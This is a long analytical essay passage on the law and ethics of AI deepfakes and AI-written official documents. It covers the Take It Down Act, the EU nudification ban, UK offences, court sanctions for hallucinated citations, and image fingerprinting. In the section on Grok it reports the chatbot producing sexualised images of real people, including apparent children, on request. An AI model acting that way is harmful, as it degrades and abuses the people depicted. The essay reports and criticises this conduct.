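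Most people do not condemn a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance, yet they do condemn making a fabricated sexual image of that person, even if nobody else ever sees it. In *Introducing the pervert's dilemma* (2020), the philosopher Carl Öhman argues that making the image looks harmless only in isolation, since in practice such images overwhelmingly show women and making them contributes to women's degradation. That is a good reason to discourage the practice, but it does not fully explain why the particular person in an image has grounds for complaint.

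In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that people's faces and voices are closely tied to their identity, and that a deepfake wrongs them when it portrays them in a way they would not agree to. This account applies even when the body is fabricated and no viewer is deceived. Taken alone, it would also condemn a good deal of political satire, since few politicians would agree to their caricatures. Sexual images are a stronger case because people ordinarily expect to decide who sees them in a sexual way, while politicians have no similar claim over who mocks them.

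The other reply is that a fabricated image can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. If an office worker's colleagues pass round such an image of the worker, they have still looked at it, and the worker still has to sit in meetings with them. Proving that the image is fake would not help, because the colleagues already know. Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the EU ban through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) that people use the tools "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" others. The regulation calls the material sexual violence and abuse. It lists dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life among the interests at stake, and does not mention reputation.

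### *Doe v. Boland*

An American court considered the objection years before generative AI. In 2004 Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, took ordinary photographs of two young children from a stock photography website and altered them into sexual images. He showed them as exhibits in three court cases to argue that defendants could not tell whether such images involved real children. The children's parents sued. In 2012 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld an award of $150,000 to each child in *Jane Doe, et al v. Dean Boland*, an opinion written by Judge Jeffrey Sutton (Sutton, 2012). That sum is the statutory minimum, so neither child had to prove how much they had lost.

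Boland argued that an altered image harms a child only if the child learns of it while still a minor and suffers psychologically as a result. *Poor Judgment Ends in Ohio Attorney Owing $300,000* (Jones, 2012) reports his complaint that the parents wanted money for harm the children "don't even know is going on". Sutton replied that the same could be said of a collector who privately keeps images of actual abuse. He reasoned that the images might still get out, and that this prospect could haunt the children for years. The harm occurred when Boland made the images and first showed them.

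The New Hampshire Supreme Court had accepted a form of the objection in *State v. Zidel* (2008). It held that the state could not punish possession of such composites, because the state's law aimed to prevent harm to children from live sexual performances and an altered photograph involves no such performance. Sutton distinguished that case because Congress had also meant to protect children's privacy and reputation. He also relied on a 2002 US Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on wholly computer-generated images but observed that altered photographs "implicate the interests of real children".

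Sutton compared the injury to defamation, but the comparison fits awkwardly. Boland had displayed the photographs before and after alteration, so nobody in the courtroom believed what the altered versions showed. The reasoning about control and the fear of circulation is stronger because it does not require anyone to be fooled. In *Ohio Lawyer Forced To Admit To Child Porn For Trial Exhibit* (2012), on his blog, the law professor Jonathan Turley called the result a disturbing extension of pornography law, since Boland had told the courts that the children took no part in the acts. Sutton accepted that Boland had meant to help defendants, not harm children, but noted that Boland could have made his point with pictures of adults.

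### The Take It Down Act

The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is a federal law that covers such composites of adults as well as children. It calls them "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images of an identifiable person made with AI or other software, including by "altering an authentic visual depiction". To qualify, an image must be one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

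The definition therefore expressly covers images that are part recorded and part AI-made, however much of the picture is new. But it depends on whether the image could pass as real, a test that suits the councillor's case better than this one. A court might decide that a large "AI" label across an image makes it distinguishable from a real one, although the label would do little to reduce the humiliation of the person shown.

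Publishing a digital forgery of an adult online is a crime if all of these are true:

- The publisher acts knowingly and without the person's consent.
- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intends harm, or the publication causes psychological, financial or reputational harm.

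For real intimate images, the Take It Down Act applies only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when somebody made or obtained the image, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. A fabricated scene never took place, so for fabricated images the condition is that the person did not consent to publication. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. For images of minors, the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse somebody sexually. The Act also covers threats to publish, but not making an image of an adult and keeping it.

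Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

The best-documented enforcement so far consists of warnings. The FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. It told the companies that they appear to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. It did not accuse them of breaking the law by making the images, since the Act does not prohibit the tools. The FTC also stated that the letters were not a formal finding.

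*Congress's attempt to criminalize nonconsensual intimate imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, points out that the Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but it is unsettled whether that law covers forgeries. The new Act could support either answer. It defines forgeries as a kind of intimate image, which favours victims, but it also creates separate offences for forgeries and leaves the 2022 law unchanged.

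### Photographs edited with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that the platform's chatbot, Grok, would sexualise photographs of real people, including children, on request. A user could reply to somebody's photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered version publicly. Users did not need editing skills or a separate app.

Estimates of the scale differ in what they counted:

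| Source | Material examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group | Images linked to 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women |
| The New York Times | About 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images over 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |

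Computer Weekly reported the first of these. The third figure for children rests on only about 100 images from a sample of 20,000 (0.5%), so by chance alone it could be a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate, because not every sexualised image meets the legal definition. The broad categories also include people in swimwear, and counting images cannot show how many of the people were real or had consented. But the totals are so large that even a much stricter count would leave a great many victims.

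In mid-January xAI restricted image editing for all users (Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026)). X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). That limit does not protect people elsewhere. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform.

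Regulators have moved much more slowly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a weakness in its age checks for pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation.

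The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If regulators let a platform leave its own chatbot out of its risk reports, those reports will not be much use.

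Plaintiffs in the United States allege that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September accuses it of training Grok on child abuse material. xAI is also defending a claim in London and has itself sued a user.

### The EU ban on the tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky reproduces the text. It reaches a provider in two situations:

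1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudify app.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation covers general-purpose editors. If an ordinary request reliably produces such an image, the provider needs safeguards such as filters, refusal training or a way to detect abuse. One accidental image would not be enough for this requirement to apply. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material. As with labelling, a private person who makes it at home may fall outside the AI Act, but national criminal law can still apply.

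The regulation and the American definition treat realism differently. Under the regulation, material counts as realistic if it credibly depicts the person's face, voice or body, even if the setting is absurd and the body does not match the real one. It is not clear that a label would take an image outside the ban. The ban excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies.

It also defines a material edit for this one kind of file. Editing an existing intimate picture counts as manipulation if it exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity, but not if it only changes the background or brightens the picture. The number of altered pixels is irrelevant here too, as is whether viewers come to believe something false.

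Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, more than double the maximum for breaching the labelling and marking duties. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For smaller firms, the maximum is again the lower of the two amounts, so a nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. That is a weak deterrent for the businesses the ban most obviously targets, although the authorities can also order a system off the market.

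The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban and that individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

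### UK law on making and on tools

UK law first targeted the people who share or make these images. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024, even if the image only appears to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences, in force since February 2026, of creating or requesting such an image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The definition covers an image that looks like a photograph of a person but "is not, or is not only", one, which closely fits a file that is part recorded and part AI-made.

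These offences do not require an intent to cause distress, and the creation offence does not require anyone else to see the image. They therefore fit the argument from control much better than the American Act, which starts with publication.

The UK government told Parliament in January 2026 that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise supplying tools designed to create fabricated sexual images of real people. Choose's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* noted doubts about whether this would cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok. A test based on what a tool is designed for would cover nudify apps but probably not a general editor with poor safeguards. The EU's second situation is meant to cover such editors.

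| | United States (federal) | EU | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image of an adult and keeping it | Not covered by the Take It Down Act | Banned for professional users; otherwise left to national law | An offence |
| Sharing it | An offence, with conditions on harm | Member states must make it an offence by June 2027 if serious harm is likely | An offence |
| Supplying the tool | No general ban | Banned, including general tools without adequate safeguards | Government plan to ban tools designed for the purpose |

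### From the poster to the tool

Rules about posters depend on the victim finding the image, somebody identifying whoever posted it, and removal coming in time to matter. All three were harder to achieve in the Grok case. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have made more than half a million others in the 48 hours that American law allows a platform to remove one image. Software that finds and blocks copies of a known image does not help with new ones.

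If making an image already wrongs the person in it, as Sutton held, then removing it always comes too late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave this reason for the EU ban, arguing that neither removing content after the harm nor being transparent about it is nearly enough. A label, which is most of what the AI Act offers the councillor, would be almost useless here. Toolmakers are also fewer and easier to find than the people who post the images, and a single filter can prevent many images.

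The European Parliament approved the package containing the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In earlier comments to the Council of the EU, Ireland backed a ban, while Finland opposed adding prohibitions that could delay the rest of the package and leave companies less time to prepare.

The American objection is about free speech. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. Unlike a law against publishing a particular image without consent, a ban on a tool can also restrict lawful pictures that the tool would have made. The EU tried to limit this problem by exempting consensual images, medical uses and tools with adequate safeguards.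 That seems a reasonable compromise, though providers won't know what "adequate" means until regulators decide some cases.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Early evidence on the ban supports some of that scepticism. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudify sites were still online on the first day, and most of the biggest were accessible from at least two EU countries. A site's operator may also be anonymous or outside Europe, so the difficulty of finding the poster applies to the operator too. The Commission's letters to app stores and search engines suggest that it expects to rely on the companies that lead users to the tools.

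## Who answers for an AI-edited document

The person who makes a fabricated image can often stay anonymous, but official documents are easier to trace because they usually carry a name. A lawyer signs a court filing, a police officer signs a report, and a consultancy prints its name on the cover. Most institutions that have dealt with AI errors in such documents hold the signer responsible for the whole document, however much of it AI wrote.

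### Court filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates AI, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

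That case is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material made up by AI. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. In Vaquill's breakdown of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database records a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers, though it is often misread as one. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

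For 466 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, the database doesn't identify the AI tool. This makes little difference to the outcome, because the signer is responsible either way. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), an Indiana lawyer filed a brief citing two cases that do not exist and told the court that the paralegal who drafted it had not used generative AI. The magistrate judge thought AI was the most logical explanation but considered this largely irrelevant, because the lawyer's fault was failing to check the citations. A court that applies the rule this way does not have to establish which words came from a model, something detection software often cannot do.

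### When the signer had no time to check

Some may object that people should not answer for errors they could not have found. The lawyer in *Davis* made a version of this argument, saying that a three-day deadline and a busy schedule had left him no time to review the paralegal's draft carefully before he filed it at 11 p.m. The magistrate judge quoted an older ruling on Rule 11, "An empty head but a pure heart is no defense." She or he also noted that the parties had already been discussing the dispute for three weeks, and that the lawyer subscribed to a legal database in which he could have checked the citations in a few minutes.

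A long summary is much harder to check than a citation, because someone has to read it against the original. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of a client's murder trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for a disciplinary investigation. Aarons called it an honest mistake, but he had asked for the summary when he took on the appeal the previous year, so he had time to check it.

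Suppose a council officer receives 400 pages of residents' comments on a bypass scheme at 3 p.m. and must summarise them by 5 p.m. Reading the comments at two minutes a page would take more than 13 hours. The officer has a model draft the summary, reads the draft and signs it. The summary lists a residents' association as supporting the scheme, although the association opposed it.

The officer could not have checked the summary, but could have avoided vouching for it. The officer could have warned the councillors by asking for another two days, or by noting on the first page that a model wrote the summary and nobody had compared it with the comments. The officer is at fault for signing without doing either, so the rule still holds despite the objection. The rule is harder to defend if a manager set the deadline and ordered the officer to sign. In that case, the council still has to answer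 to the residents' association for the error, but the manager deserves most of the blame within the council.

Courts can consider a lawyer's circumstances when setting a penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware brief that contained authorities invented by AI. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

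### Police reports and the first draft

Some police departments use software that drafts reports from the audio or video of officers' body cameras. Section 13663 of California's Penal Code has regulated these reports since January 2026. An agency's policy must require the officer to sign the report and confirm that its facts are "true and correct". The report must also list each AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

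The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the version that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also record who used the AI and which recordings the software worked from. These records make it possible to trace an error. Suppose a suspect says on camera "I didn't push him", and compare three possible histories of the report:

| AI's first draft | Signed report | Likely explanation |
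|---|---|---|
| He admitted pushing the man | He admitted pushing the man | The AI made the error and the officer missed it |
| He denied pushing the man | He admitted pushing the man | The error came in after the draft, probably from the officer |
| He admitted pushing the man | He denied pushing the man | The officer corrected the AI |

The officer is responsible for the signed report in both of the first two cases, but the first suggests carelessness and the second may be a lie. Nobody could tell them apart without the draft. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could then blame the AI, and that carelessness is much less serious than lying on the stand. When the governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that the most popular product, Axon's Draft One, kept no log of who wrote what. Departments would have to get Axon to change it, save the drafts themselves or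 stop using it.

The law has gaps. It requires agencies to keep only the first AI draft, so if an officer asks the software for a second version, the changes in that version could look like the officer's own. Its definition of AI covers systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but may not cover a general chatbot that an officer pastes typed notes into. A draft also does not count as the officer's statement, which is fair to an officer who corrected it but may make it harder for a defence lawyer to use the draft as evidence that the officer's story changed.

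Other places are still deciding what to require. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November 2026 that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written reports.

### Consultants and researchers

Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which contained invented sources, is an example of the rule applied through a contract. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, and Deloitte refunded the final instalment. The corrected version had 127 references, down from 141. Neither the department nor Deloitte treated the errors as the software's responsibility.

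Deloitte tried to confine the damage to part of its report by insisting that its findings stood. That could be true of findings based on its own inspection of the department's computer system. It is much less convincing for findings based on published research, because readers use the references to check them. A false reference also gives readers a reason to doubt whether anyone checked the rest of the report.

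Scientific publishing also holds people responsible for what they submit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow chatbots as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy. For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest meetings in machine learning, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. A paper with invented references could be rejected without review, and reviewers who submitted a model's false claims could have their own papers rejected.

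The conference and the California law both require people to disclose that they used AI and to answer for any errors. Under the EU's rule for published text, accepting responsibility can replace disclosure.

### The EU exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, a professional user must disclose that a text is AI-made or AI-altered if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly, to include local politics, health and consumer safety. Advice to a single client or a note on a company's internal network does not count as published.

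The duty disappears if two conditions are met:

1. A person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the first condition is met only if the reviewer knows the subject, examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and neither is a quick approval or a review by another AI system. If AI changes the substance after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. A newspaper could therefore lose the exemption if its software rewrites an article's opening paragraph five minutes after approval.

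If the council published the survey report on the bypass, a proper reviewer would look for the 2024 survey and find that it never happened. The exemption rewards this check, which would protect readers, while a label reading "AI-modified" would leave the false figure in place. Publishers also have a reason to want the exemption, because experiments found that AI labels make people trust even true headlines less. According to PPC Land (2026), the exemption shifts a publisher's exposure instead of removing it, since a publisher who drops the label has to take responsibility for the text.

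The case against the exemption is that readers cannot tell whether the review happened. If a website publishes 100 AI-written articles a day, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time editors. Adding a label would take almost no work. Falsely claiming a review would be just as easy, and the page would look the same as a properly reviewed one. The publisher must make the responsible person's name or function and contact details easy to find, but does not have to show on the page what that person checked. The exemption is also based on the assumption that readers care only about accuracy, when some may want to know whether a columnist wrote the column.

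On balance, the exemption seems justified for facts, provided that authorities ask publishers for evidence of their reviews before a scandal forces them to. It would work badly for pictures, and the Act has no equivalent for deepfakes. An editor can remove an invented survey from a report, but if an editor reviewed the councillor's picture and published it anyway, the folder would still be missing.

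### Copyright: dividing the work

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that existing copyright law protects what a person contributed to a work but not the parts whose expression AI determined. Authors do not lose their copyright by using AI as a tool, but a prompt alone generally does not make the user the author of the result, because the user does not control how the model carries it out. People can still claim their own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the output, their creative changes to AI material, and the way they selected and arranged it. Anyone registering a work must exclude AI-made parts that are more than trivial.

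The Office had already applied this approach to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, in February 2023. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. The Office replaced the original registration with one covering the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. Kashtanova had retouched some of the pictures in Photoshop. The Office found the changes to one character's mouth too slight to count as authorship, but accepted that more substantial edits could qualify.

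Courts have so far said less about mixed works. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose applicant had named an AI system as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because the applicant claimed no human authorship, the ruling did not decide how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. The artist Jason Allen raised that question more directly in a suit he filed in Colorado in 2024. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture, which the Office refused to register because he would not exclude the Midjourney material.

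In the survey report, this approach would give the author copyright in the 988 human words and leave the 12 AI-made words unprotected. Dividing responsibility the same way would make the author answer for the 988 accurate words and leave nobody to answer for the 12 false ones, since a model cannot pay compensation or lose a professional licence. The public loses nothing when a sentence has no copyright owner, because anyone may use it, but people harmed by a false sentence bear the loss themselves if nobody is responsible for it.

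Readers also rely on a document as a whole. A copyright applicant usually knows which parts a model made and can list them for the Office, but a judge reading a brief or a councillor reading a report sees one continuous text with one name on it. People can divide responsibility, as when co-defendants share damages or each contributor to a book signs a chapter, because a person is still responsible for each part. An artist in Kashtanova's position could therefore be liable for publishing a defamatory picture despite having no copyright in it.

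## Removing, correcting and compensating

Holding somebody responsible for a false sentence or picture does not repair the damage. A council can cut an invented survey out of a report and republish the rest, but the false part of a picture is harder to separate from the true part. If a platform deletes the councillor's picture, it also deletes an accurate record of the street and the moment, and proof of what the forger did. If it leaves the picture up, the false image of the banknotes keeps spreading.

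Evidence has been lost through deletion before. In 2020 Human Rights Watch found that 619 of the 5,396 social media items cited in its reports, about 11%, were gone. The risk is greater for mixed files, because a platform that removed every AI-altered picture of a politician would also remove genuine evidence that somebody had only sharpened with AI.

### Four remedies for one picture

| Remedy | Who can order it | Speed | Harm that remains |
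|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | A court, or the platform under its rules or after a legal notice | Hours if the platform acts, weeks or months through a court | Earlier viewers still believe it, copies survive elsewhere, and evidence may be lost |
| Label | The platform; an EU authority, but only against a professional who made the deepfake | Minutes, once somebody decides | The banknotes stay visible |
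| Replacement by the original | Usually nobody, though the poster or platform can choose it | As fast as the photographer can supply the file | Earlier viewers may never return to the post |
| Correction sent to viewers | Usually nobody, though the platform can choose it; an English court can order a losing publisher to print a summary of the judgment | A day or so for a platform, after a trial for a court | Some of the impression survives the correction |

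In the first hours, speed matters more than the choice of remedy. Suppose a picture would eventually reach a million people, and half of those who haven't yet seen it do so every six hours. Removing it after six hours keeps it from 500,000 people, and removing it after a day keeps it from 62,500. After 48 hours, the limit American law sets for intimate images, removal keeps it from about 3,900.

Replacement suits a mixed file best, because it removes the AI-made banknotes and keeps the recorded street. It requires the original press photograph and permission from the photographer, who normally owns the copyright. It also leaves hundreds of angry comments about money under a picture of a folder, so the platform should say what it changed and keep the altered version for investigators. The closest EU law comes to a right to replacement is the data protection right to have inaccurate personal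 data corrected, but it is unclear how far that right covers a stranger's post.

Only the platform knows who saw the picture, so only the platform can send those people a correction. Facebook did something similar in 2020, when it began messaging users who had interacted with harmful false posts about Covid-19 that it had since removed.

### How platforms block copies

Removing one post does little if others keep uploading the picture. An ordinary hash can't catch altered copies, so platforms use *perceptual fingerprints* such as PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019. It works in three steps:

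1. The software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
2. It converts the grid into 256 numbers that describe broad patterns of light and dark.
3. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 bits. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, report that PDQ's developers consider 30 or fewer a confident match. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would come that close about once in 10³⁸ comparisons.

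The fingerprint bits of real pictures are not random, so unrelated pictures can match. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open collection of pictures, reports false matches from pHash, the 64-bit fingerprint that inspired PDQ. Unrelated pictures of a small object on a plain background, such as a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, had fingerprints that differed by a single bit. PDQ has four times as many bits and a quality score that flags pictures too uniform to compare, which should reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

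The councillor's picture raises a different problem, because the false version is meant to resemble the genuine one. The envelope covers about 82 of the 4,096 cells in PDQ's grid and replaces a folder of roughly the same size, so the fingerprints of the two pictures could easily differ by only a dozen bits. A platform that put the envelope picture on its block list with a limit of 30 bits would then also block the press photograph.

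Tests by police researchers suggest that this would be common. Dalins and Wilson, with Boudry, altered 225,887 pictures from Australian investigations. Adding a line of text changed fewer than 20 bits in the vast majority of cases, and usually fewer than 10. Adding an opaque police logo a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side pushed just over half of the pictures past the limit, and the rest still matched. On a square picture, such a logo covers about 6% of the area, three times as much as the envelope.

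Cropping had the opposite effect. Removing less than 5% of a picture changed its fingerprint by more than 30 bits, and removing about 20% made the fingerprint close to random. Somebody could therefore trim the edges of the envelope picture and upload it freely, while the newspaper's uncropped photograph stayed blocked.

A stricter limit of two bits would probably spare the press photograph and would still catch nearly all plain reposts, since changing the file format altered no bits in 94.85% of the police pictures and two bits in another 5.01%. But it would miss copies with an added caption. A better solution is to store the fingerprints of both the original and the false version, and block an upload only if it is clearly closer to the false one. That requires having the original, and it would not work well on cropped copies, whose fingerprints are far from both.

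A more detailed second comparison does not solve this problem. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested software that matches points of detail between an upload and the stored picture, and found that it did not improve detection at the same rate of false matches. This check could make matters worse for the councillor, because it would find matching detail across the 98% of the picture that nobody changed.

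Young and colleagues recommend human review when fingerprints may collide. StopNCII, a scheme run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, allows for this. An adult who fears that an intimate image will spread selects it on their own device, which calculates the fingerprint, so the image never leaves the device. StopNCII sends the fingerprint to participating companies, which look for matches and remove those that break their own rules on intimate images. A match is therefore a reason to check a picture and doesn't by itself require its removal. If the fingerprint of a fabricated nude also matched the clothed holiday photograph it was made from, a company that applied its rules properly would leave the photograph up.

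Such schemes protect privacy less well than they appear to. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable pictures from PDQ fingerprints, and others that produced a chosen match. A fingerprint database therefore needs almost as much protection as the pictures themselves.

### What a correction leaves behind

Corrections generally work, but not completely. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. Fewer did so if the correction also gave another cause, such as evidence of arson.

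That finding favours the press photograph over a bare warning. A warning that the picture has been altered leaves viewers wondering what the councillor was holding, and the only answer they have seen is money. The press photograph gives them a different answer by showing the folder.

In three studies published in 2018, Robert Nash showed some participants a genuine photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or of Prince William's wedding, and showed others a version with protesters and unrest added. The doctored pictures had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the event. The effects were similar when the picture carried a written disclaimer that it was doctored, or when the editing was deliberately poor. Warnings did not eliminate the effect of Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake confessions either.

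People can also drop a false belief and keep the dislike it caused. Emily Thorson (2016) called this a "belief echo". In her experiments, people who read a damaging claim about a politician and then a convincing correction still rated the politician lower than people who had never read the claim. The councillor could therefore lose votes over the envelope even among people who accept the correction.

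Corrections are still worth making despite these effects. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a false claim's remaining influence after a correction was small on average. It was larger when the correction came late, when people had seen the claim several times or when the claim came from a credible source. All three could apply to a picture that two large accounts reshared. The campaign group Avaaz, which wants platforms to notify everybody who saw a false post, commissioned an experiment in which corrections in a simulated Facebook feed cut belief in false posts by almost half. In real feeds, many people would scroll past the notice.

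Evidence from X shows how much delay weakens a correction. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 40,074 posts for which users had proposed Community Notes, the platform's crowd-written corrections. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% compared with similar posts without one. Over the posts' whole lives the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts came before the note.

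### Actual and fixed damages

Money can compensate for harm that a correction doesn't undo, if a court can put a figure on that harm. *Actual damages* cover the loss that the claimant proves. Damage to reputation is hard to value and prove, because reputation has no market price and voters who changed their minds seldom explain why. In England, a defamation claimant must also show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation, or is likely to. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's real impact as well as its wording.

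Suppose the councillor loses a seat that would have paid £45,000 over the rest of the term, and a court thinks there was a 30% chance that the picture decided the election. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would award nothing for the seat. A court that compensates for lost chances, as English courts sometimes do when the outcome depended on other people's choices, might award £13,500.

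*Statutory damages* avoid the problem by fixing a sum or a range in advance, such as the $150,000 minimum that each child received in *Doe v. Boland*. If the owner registered the work in time, American copyright law offers between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 for wilful copying. The result is odd for the envelope picture, in which the forger copied 98% of the press photograph. The photographer might collect a large sum for a lost licence fee of $200, while the councillor, whose reputation suffered, would have to prove a loss.

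Fixed sums can also be excessive, since they need not reflect the harm. The proposed US NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over AI-made copies of a person's voice and likeness, with platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared the bill in June, as Manfredi reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (2026). The version its sponsors introduced in 2025 also covered recordings and pictures in which the person really appeared, if an edit had "materially altered" the fundamental character of the appearance. Adding an envelope of banknotes arguably does that. A platform that could owe $750,000 for wrongly keeping a picture, and little or nothing for wrongly removing one, would probably remove the press photograph too.

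Paying damages does not correct the record. A refund like Deloitte's can settle a contract dispute, but a councillor who receives damages two years later still needs voters to know about the folder.

### Finding the editor and keeping the evidence

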